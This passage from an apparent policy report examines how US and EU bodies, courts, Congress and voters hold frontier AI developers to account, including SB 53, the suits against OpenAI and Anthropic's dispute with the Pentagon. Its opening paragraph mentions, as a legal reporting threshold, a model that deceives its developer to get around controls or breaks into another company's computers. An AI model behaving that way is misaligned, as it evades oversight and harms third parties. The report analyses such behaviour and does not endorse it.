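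Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, as does harm on the catastrophic scale. Otherwise, loss of control counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model could therefore break into another company's computers and copy private data without its developer having to report it under this law.

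A large developer that misses a report, publishes a false statement or fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for it. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.01% of that revenue, and the European ceiling is 300 times as high. A penalty that small is unlikely to deter a company by its cost alone. The publicity may still have some effect, since a court would have found that the company broke its own safety rules.

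Letting companies write the rules that the state then enforces is a deliberate choice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that California leaves developers to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators learn from the evidence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

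A company can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less, because a framework that commits it to "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than one that names the tests. The Carnegie report treats how much detail frameworks should contain as an open question of implementation, along with which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and co-authors also conclude that California needs to strengthen its means of evaluating models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The state has so far made more progress in trusting developers than in checking on them, and SB 53 gives no agency the right to test a model, as the Commission may in Europe. One of the report's contributors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI.

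Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions from a stronger, earlier version of the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Developers can lobby the politicians who give state bodies the power to penalise them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's law, partly because of changes that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also provides for a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises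 banks and insurers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has not yet been able to penalise anyone under it.

Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and co-authors credit SB 53 with inspiring the Illinois and New York laws. The three states could compare what a developer tells each of them, and a company that wants to keep one set of procedures has a reason to follow the strictest law. But if the federal government succeeds in overriding state AI laws, all three could become unenforceable.

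### Charity law and consumer law

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained more from OpenAI under charity law than anyone had yet obtained under a law about AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. Attorneys general supervise charities in their states and can go to court if a charity uses its assets for something other than its purpose. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. To do this, it needed Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California not to object.

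OpenAI also needed to move quickly. It had raised $40 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank, and the Florida Attorney General notes that half of this depended on lifting the cap on investors' profits by early 2026. A long lawsuit could have cost the company billions even if it won, so the two attorneys general had a strong position without imposing a fine or obtaining a court order.

Jennings and Bonta announced in October 2025 that they would not oppose the change, and OpenAI accepted conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

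The conditions preserved the nonprofit's oversight of the business, which the original proposal would have ended. OpenAI also had to justify its plan before carrying it out. But the body that can stop a release is inside OpenAI, and it has less autonomy than O'Donnell requires of an overseer, because most members of the Foundation's board also sit on the board of the company it oversees. The attorneys general remain outside OpenAI and can sue if they learn that it has abandoned its charitable mission or broken its undertakings.

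This method works only once or twice. Most of OpenAI's competitors never were charities, and OpenAI itself has now got the consent it needed.

Consumer law covers many more companies because every state has a statute against deceiving customers. Florida's suit of 1 June 2026 relies on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a state ask a court to stop something that harms the public. The Florida Attorney General argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable and safe for families when it was neither. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides and assisted mass shooters, and that it has tens of thousands of users under 13 in Florida. No court has ruled on these claims.

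The advantage of such a law is that the state has to prove only that OpenAI misled people or treated them unfairly while doing business in Florida, not that it broke a rule about AI. But the law deals best with what a company tells its customers, and is much less suited to a decision inside a laboratory about a model that no customer has used.

Florida's statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. A court might treat one misleading campaign as a single violation, but if it counted each of 10,000 misled users, the maximum would be $100 million. The total in California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face also depends on how the court counts violations. Both states also want court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, and these could cost the company more than the penalties.

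The claim against Sam Altman personally is more unusual. To win it, Florida has to show that he took part in the deception, or that he knew about it and had the authority to control it. The complaint therefore asserts that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. If a court accepts that reasoning, other executives who approve releases will have reason to worry. Otherwise, the company and ultimately its investors will pay any judgment.

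Florida disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to a federal court. Other states have since filed suits, including eight that coordinated theirs in October 2026. In the United States, the older laws have so far led to more formal action against developers than the new ones.

### Courts and private plaintiffs

A court can compel witnesses, award damages and order a company to stop what it is doing, but only in a case brought by someone with the legal right to bring it.

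A person injured by a product usually sues for negligence. The plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and what the harm was. Causation is often hard to prove with a chatbot, because the company can point to other influences on the user's life. Negligence claims also fit injuries that have already happened, so someone who fears what the next model might do has nothing to be compensated for yet.

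On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX (formerly xAI) in San Francisco, seeking a halt to further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

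California's Unfair Competition Law used to let almost anyone sue on behalf of the public. In 2004 voters narrowed it, and a private plaintiff now has to have lost money or property because of the practice. That is hard to show for a group whose complaint concerns a future catastrophe. The state's Supreme Court made it easier in 2023 by allowing a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time countering a policy that threatened its mission. Such spending counts if the organisation would have made it without the lawsuit. Public Citizen and its allies could therefore argue that they have diverted money and staff to dealing with the risks of AI.

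They must then show that the companies' conduct is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. No statute forbids training a very capable model, so they will have to rely heavily on "unfair". The companies will probably reply that California's legislature considered the dangers of frontier models and chose in SB 53 to require disclosure instead of a halt, and that a judge should not overrule it. This seems a strong reply. Even a judge who found the conduct unfair could order much less than the plaintiffs want, such as more testing or plainer warnings.

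The leaders' warnings are useful evidence, but what they prove is uncertain. In the interview Inside IT reported, Virkkunen suggested that such statements could be part of the companies' marketing, and added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The plaintiffs need a judge to take the warnings at face value. The defendants can hardly say their chief executives were exaggerating, but they can say a risk worth warning about is not the same as an unfair practice.

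Private plaintiffs who win under this law can obtain an order against the practice and get back money the company took from them. They can't collect damages, and only public prosecutors can recover civil penalties, so even a complete victory for Public Citizen would bring no fine.

A private suit can also bring out information that a state body then uses. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had to read aloud from his personal diary. He had written, about switching to a for-profit, that "making the money for us sounds great and all". Less than a month later the Florida Attorney General quoted that line, which the state had not needed a subpoena to get.

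### The White House Accord

The federal government has instead relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House set deadlines. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

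The accord meets some of Bovens's seven elements of accountability. The companies are the actors, and they have taken on an obligation, though a voluntary one, that concerns their own conduct. The forum is less clear. It could be the White House, which obtained the promises, or the auditors, who will see the evidence. An auditor can question a company's staff, ask for reasons and form a judgement, which supplies three more elements in some form, but the company chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it.

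The last element is the possibility of consequences, and the accord itself sets none. A company that misses the deadline breaks a promise but not the law. The president could embarrass it, or officials could withhold government contracts, which would be serious for companies that sell to the state. Informal consequences like these might be enough to qualify as accountability, but it would be weak and unpredictable, because whether anything happened would depend on the president's wishes and not on what the auditor found.

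An attorney general could still sue a company for deception if it falsely tells the public that it meets the accord's standards, much as Florida has sued OpenAI over its advertising. Judges also look at an industry's standards when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, so the January standards could help a plaintiff in a negligence case. They could equally help a defendant that had met them, particularly if the companies have a large part in writing them. An auditor's report would be useful in either kind of case if someone outside the company could obtain it.

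### Powers and their use by early December 2026

| Body | What it may demand | What it may impose | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, information, access to models | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; changes to a model, or its restriction, withdrawal or recall | Requests to more than 30 companies since August 2026; no formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December |
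| California, New York and Illinois, under their frontier laws | Safety frameworks and incident reports; in California also summaries of risk from internal use | Penalties through a court: up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | California's duties in force since January 2026, with key questions of implementation still open; New York's begin in January 2027 |
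| Attorneys general of California and Delaware, under charity law | An account of how a charity uses its assets | A lawsuit to block a transaction or protect the assets | Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, October 2025 |
| State attorneys general, under consumer and nuisance law | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Penalties, repayment and orders to stop, through a court | Suits against OpenAI by Florida in June 2026, by eight states in October and by California in November |
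| Courts, when a private plaintiff sues | Evidence and testimony from both sides | Damages for negligence; repayment and orders to stop under California's unfair competition law | Public Citizen and others sued five companies on 12 November 2026 |
| White House, under the Accord | What companies agree to provide | Nothing under the accord itself | Auditors due by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |

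## How state bodies check one another's treatment of developers

A government can fail the public by going easy on a dangerous developer, favouring one company over its rivals, or punishing a company for the wrong reason. Horizontal accountability, in O'Donnell's strict sense, is one state body checking another, and it exists to catch such failures. The actor held to account is the agency, minister or president who dealt with the developer, not the developer itself.

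Courts are better at catching unfair punishment than excessive leniency. A punished company can sue because it has lost something, and a frontier developer can afford the lawyers. Most people endangered by a lax regulator cannot show a judge an injury, and since 1985 the US Supreme Court has presumed that judges may not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Checking leniency therefore falls mainly to the legislature, which can question officials and write stricter laws.

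Checks on favouritism are harder to classify. A rival that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, and a department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can investigate how officials awarded it. But President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. An inspector general whom the president can remove so easily has less autonomy than O'Donnell's definition requires.

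### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) records the facts, most of them undisputed. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the military's use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

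On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Rita Lin, the judge in California, later observed that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it.

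Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the government then took three measures:

- President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post on 27 February, to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- Hegseth announced in a post about an hour later that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.
- Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, which excluded it from supplying the department's sensitive systems.

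The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation relied on two statutes, one from 2010 and the other the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed the 2010 law out of concern about attacks on military systems through their suppliers. Under that law, a supply chain risk exists if an adversary might sabotage such a system, build harmful functions into it, or undermine it in some other way.

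The 2010 law also requires the secretary to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell the relevant congressional committees which ones he considered and why they would not suffice. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters, none of which discussed any alternative. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the four-page assessment came from Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

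### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. A company excluded under the 2018 Act can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law and the two social media orders in Judge Lin's court in San Francisco.

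Lin provisionally blocked those measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that openly insisting on its contract terms does not make a supplier a potential saboteur. The record contained little to support the sabotage charge. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company cannot reach a model once the department has deployed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's claim during the case. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

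Lin left the department free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic through its ordinary purchasing powers. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the power to act as he did.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the 2018 Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions the department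 considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The majority's fear has some basis, because a developer trains each new model and even careful tests may miss a tendency it has built in. Lin answered that the same is true of other AI suppliers, as the government conceded, so Anthropic differed only in that officials no longer trusted it. The two courts also disagreed about why officials had lost that trust. Lin attributed it mainly to Anthropic's public statements. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives the other explanation in its title, that the designation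 followed from the contract terms the company refused.

The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, but the September ruling left Lin's judgment against the wider measures in place. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse judged that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

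### Whether a sanction without reasons is accountability

Hegseth made his own argument about accountability, writing that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic, which nobody had elected, was trying to limit what an elected government could lawfully do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more careful version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer accepts that national security should not end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to what the military needs from a supplier its operations depend on.

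This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. It is a much weaker argument for forbidding unrelated companies to deal with Anthropic, which goes well beyond what a dissatisfied customer can do. "All lawful uses" also provides only as much restraint as the law does, and Anthropic's position was that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If that is right, Congress should set the limits, and neither the company nor the secretary is a good substitute.

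The department's treatment of Anthropic falls short of accountability by Bovens's definition. The department announced the penalty before assembling its reasons, so it did not judge an account, however severe the penalty was. Anthropic did explain its refusal, in months of emails about what Claude could and could not do reliably. But the penalty rested on a different charge, that the company might sabotage its own product. Officials never put that charge to Anthropic before acting on it, and the company learned its factual basis only through the lawsuit. Michael dated his assessment 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result and called it final.

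Some sanctions cannot wait for a hearing. A government that wants to freeze a suspected terrorist's money cannot warn the owner first, and Lin accepted that in a real emergency the hearing can follow the penalty. The 2018 Act has a shortened procedure for urgent cases, and the D.C. Circuit held that the department could use it. A sanction can therefore come before its justification and still be part of accountability, as long as the official must justify it to somebody who can reject the justification. Anthropic's case met that condition only because the company went to court. The judges in Washington then deferred heavily to the department's prediction, so the department still had to justify its decision but could do so easily.

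Congress was also supposed to act as a check. Lin noted that the committees never asked for the explanation missing from Hegseth's letters, although the law entitled them to it. Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency at the time, which may be why the committees didn't ask.

The courts could protect Anthropic from the government, but that did not make Anthropic answer to the public. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* points out that on 25 February, during the dispute, the company dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, which was not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. The department penalised Anthropic that same week over two narrower limits that the company had kept, not over the dropped pledge.

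The lawsuits also did not settle whether the government had favoured a rival. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic, and Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". That was a competitor's opinion, and testing it would require comparing the terms the Pentagon offered each company. A congressional committee or an auditor is better placed to do that than a judge hearing Anthropic's complaint.

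### Washington against the states

The second conflict is over whether the American states may regulate AI developers at all. Supporters of a federal override argue that one national standard would be better than fifty state standards, and that California should not in effect make rules for the whole country. Opponents reply that the federal government has no comprehensive standard to offer.

Congress has so far declined to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That November a similar measure was proposed for the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties, including Rob Bonta of California, wrote to Congress to oppose it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out.

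In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still had to persuade judges. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes the fight over Colorado's law as the test case.

In June 2026, House members from both parties proposed a narrower version that would override state laws related to AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*; GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*). The White House was also discussing a deal with Congress that would pair limits on state AI laws with new protections for children online. *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that no text existed yet and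 that a coalition of states had subpoenaed OpenAI that same day.

The effect of any override would depend heavily on its wording. One confined to AI development would most clearly threaten the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The suits against OpenAI over its chatbot rest on general consumer law and would probably survive unless Congress wrote the override broadly.

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal regulation. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists their requests, including expert federal oversight of safety testing and a government-led response to incidents with public findings. They also wanted the states to keep their own power to oversee the industry. Their position is compatible with a national standard that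 sets a minimum and does not exclude the states. The case for overriding state laws is much stronger if Congress would replace them than if it would only suspend them. By late October, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and no statute had displaced the states' laws, though they could still be challenged in court.

The states' role is only partly horizontal accountability. A state attorney general can sue a federal agency that acts unlawfully, which is a check in O'Donnell's sense. A letter to Congress contributes to such checks only indirectly. A state's suit against a developer is not horizontal accountability, but it reduces the harm that federal leniency does to the public, because the developer still has to answer to the state. A federal override of state law would remove some of that protection without making federal officials more willing to act.

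### Congress and commitments made without a statute

The White House Accord presents Congress with an unusual problem, because the companies made their promises to the president and Congress cannot enforce them.

Congress can still find out what was promised and whether anyone is keeping to it. A committee can call in officials and ask what they will do if a company misses a deadline, or whether a company received anything in return for signing. It can ask the Government Accountability Office to examine how agencies are carrying out the accord. It can also subpoena the companies, which may be easier than questioning the White House. Presidents often claim a privilege to keep their advisers' discussions confidential, and a company has no such privilege of its own.

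Congress's stronger powers are legislative. It could use its control over spending to forbid agencies to buy AI from a developer that has not had an outside audit. It could also write the commitments developers made to one president into a statute with penalties, which would make them legal duties that last beyond his term.

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which changes the first set of powers far more than the second. The majority party chooses the committee chairs, who decide on hearings and usually control subpoenas, while members of the minority can do little more than write letters. The timing is convenient because the accord's first deadlines fall just before and just after the new chairs take over. The chairs could also ask Hegseth for the explanation missing from his letters about Anthropic.

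A new law, however, needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress would face the same obstacles in defining "supply-chain risk" more clearly, which would be the simplest way to resolve the disagreement between the courts. For at least its first two years, the new majority will probably find it easier to make officials explain their actions than to impose consequences on them.

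### Deadlock

A critic could reasonably say that these checks mostly block action. Two courts have given Anthropic opposite rulings. Congress has repeatedly refused to displace the state laws and has not passed a comprehensive federal law, and from January a hostile Congress and the president will be able to block each other. Developers keep training models in the meantime, so deadlock among state bodies leaves many of the most important decisions to the companies.

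O'Donnell answered this in an earlier essay, *Delegative Democracy* (1994). He accepted that decisions are slow, and sometimes stall, when several independent powers share in making them. But he thought such decisions were better protected against gross mistakes and more likely to be carried out than those of a president who acts alone.

The Anthropic case partly supports this reply. Lin's provisional order delayed the wider measures for five months. In that time the government abandoned its claim that the company could shut Claude down mid-operation, and it showed the court no harm from the delay. Anthropic had estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026. If they had taken full effect in March, the company would have suffered much of that damage while the government was giving up its main reason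 for them.

The value of delay depends on what it leaves in place. In Anthropic's case, delay preserved an arrangement that had worked for two years, in which the department tested each model before using it. Delaying general rules on frontier AI leaves few federal rules in place, and the harm from that could grow as models become more capable. So delay is easier to defend when officials want to punish a particular company than when a legislature is deciding what every company must do.

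When speed matters, officials can act first and justify the decision soon afterwards to someone who can reverse it. The urgent procedure in the 2018 Act works roughly this way. It is a safeguard only if courts are willing to ask whether there was really an emergency, and the full D.C. Circuit may soon have to decide how closely courts should examine such claims.

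## Voters and elections

Voters can replace most of the officials who decide how to treat an AI developer, but they cannot replace the people who run one. Elections affect developers only through a chain of three steps:

1. Voters choose legislators, governors, the president and, in 43 of the 50 American states, the attorney general.
2. These officials write rules for developers or enforce the rules that exist.
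3. The rules oblige a developer to do something, and a regulator or court can penalise it for refusing.

The relation between voters and officials is vertical accountability, and the last step is state oversight of developers.

### What each step loses

Members of the House of Representatives face the voters every two years, presidents and most governors every four, and senators every six. A developer can release several models between elections. A voter has only one vote for each office to express views on prices, wars, immigration and AI. Someone who wants strict AI rules but dislikes the taxes of the party offering them has to decide which matters more, and the winner can't tell from the result what that person decided. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that free elections can still give people no real choice if both parties in a two-party democracy permit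 unlawful surveillance. The same would be true if both parties were equally lenient with developers.

A minor issue can decide only close races. If a share *s* of all voters switches from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by 2*s*. An issue that makes 1% of voters switch can therefore decide only races with a margin under two percentage points.

Voters also need to know what a company did and which official could have prevented it. California's lawyers say OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents it later acknowledged to them. A voter who heard about the attack on Hugging Face would still have struggled to tell which official to blame. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, but any one representative has only one of the House's 435 votes and may have wanted such a law.

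At the second step, a legislator can promise a law but needs a majority in each chamber and usually the signature of a governor or president. An attorney general can sue under existing law without asking the legislature, so this is the shortest route from voters to a developer. The elected attorneys general of Florida and California have both sued OpenAI. The route is longer in the European Union. Voters there elect national governments, which nominate the commissioners, and the European Parliament, which approves them. The AI Office works under those commissioners.

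At the last step, voters' anger results in a fine or a court order against the company. Voters can remove an elected official, but a chief executive answers to a board of directors and usually keeps the job when the company loses a lawsuit.

People outside a developer's home country have the least influence over it. Europeans have the AI Office, but they have no say over the officials in California or Washington who oversee the company where it trains its models. Most other countries have no regulator with comparable powers. Even Bogiatzis-Gibbons, who wants the people affected by AI to control it, concedes that states are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote. American law also bars foreign citizens living abroad from giving money to candidates.

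### Whether informed voters punish officials

Vertical accountability depends on voters learning about bad conduct and then voting against whoever was responsible. Metaketa I, a group of coordinated field experiments, tested whether voters do this. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the combined results.

Seven research teams planned randomised trials in six countries. They agreed on their measures and analysis before seeing any data, which made it harder to select flattering results afterwards. The trial in India was not completed, leaving one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico and two in Uganda. In the two months before an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters factual, non-partisan information about the politician or party in office, by flyer, text message or video. The information in Benin covered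 how actively legislators took part in parliament, and in Mexico it covered the misuse of municipal money. The teams then compared these voters with similar ones who had received nothing.

Whether a fact is good or bad news depends partly on what the voter expected. Except in Mexico, the teams first asked voters how well they thought the politician was performing (*P*) and compared the answer with the facts (*Q*). News was good if *Q* was higher than *P*, or if the two were equal and *Q* was above the median, and bad otherwise. The correlation between *P* and *Q* was only 0.05, so voters knew very little about their politicians' performance.

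The information made almost no difference. Across 24,007 observations, good news raised the vote for the politician in office by 0.62 percentage points. Bad news, which the researchers had expected to lower it, raised it by 0.36 points. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and overall turnout did not change measurably. The researchers repeated the analysis in 18,886 ways, varying choices such as which candidates to include, and bad news had a significant effect on vote choice in only 0.6% of them. The information did not change what voters thought of the politicians' honesty or effort, which probably explains why it did not change their votes.

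The main criticism is that the trials could have missed an effect large enough to matter. They could reliably detect an effect only if about 5 in every 100 voters changed their vote. The 95% confidence interval for bad news runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5, and a 2.8-point loss would unseat many politicians in close races.

The method of delivery may also have weakened the effect. Someone who reads a flyer alone does not know whether the neighbours have read it. Three teams therefore also gave the information in public. Good news then had a large effect, though this result came mainly from one trial, and bad news still had no effect. A flyer also cannot reproduce the effect of a scandal that is in the news for weeks. In Brazil, however, published audits reduced the vote for corrupt mayors, especially where local radio could report them.

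Trevor Incerti's later *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020) pooled experiments on corruption. Voters punished corrupt candidates by roughly zero percentage points in field experiments, which took place in real elections, and by about 32 points in survey experiments, which only asked people how they would vote. Incerti thinks that weak treatments may partly explain the first figure, and that the second is inflated because respondents give up nothing by condemning a corrupt candidate. Polls in which people say that AI will affect their vote may be inflated for the same reason.

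Metaketa I tested a fairly easy case, in which voters received information about the politician's or party's own record. To punish an official for being lenient with an AI company, a voter has to judge the company, decide what the official should have done about it, and care about this more than about everything else on the ballot.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected the whole House, about a third of the Senate and many governors, and Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI was much more prominent than in earlier campaigns. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats advertised on what it calls tech accountability, at an estimated cost of $60 million. For 2020 to 2024, the group had found two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight is a campaign group that wants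 Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to count generously, but that can't explain such a large increase.

The advertisements most often linked technology companies and data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Most were not about frontier models. According to GZERO Media, Abigail Spanberger had won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 partly by arguing that data centres should "pay their fair share" for electricity. Some candidates in 2026 warned about the dangers of AI or about companies using it to deny people health care. In Kansas, a group called Alliance for a Better Future supported a Republican, who lost, with an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

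The clearest results came from local ballot measures, in which voters decide a question themselves. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 measures. They approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant 2026). Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

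Voters decide ballot measures directly, without legislators, so the resulting rule follows their wishes much more closely. But these measures regulate buildings, so voters in Edgewater could not decide how OpenAI tests an agent. If a town keeps a data centre out, the company can look for another town, or perhaps another country, without changing its models.

The polls give very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. In NBC's exit poll, however, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to *The AI factions* (Gage 2026). Both findings can be right if the pollsters asked different questions, because a voter can name only one main reason for a vote but can call several issues major. NBC's question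 also included data centres, which had become tied to concerns about electricity bills. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Many people seem to have had a firm opinion on AI, but few seem to have chosen a candidate because of it.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* instead attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that AI probably contributed through issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the feeling that government serves the wealthy.

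Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were AI boosters, based on the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. This figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too, whatever voters thought about AI.

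Elections can also influence officials before anyone votes. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Mamo thought they were responding to public resistance, but he had not seen their private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the shift evidently did not decide either race. It may still have changed policy, an effect that studies of how people voted do not measure.

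### What the campaign groups spent

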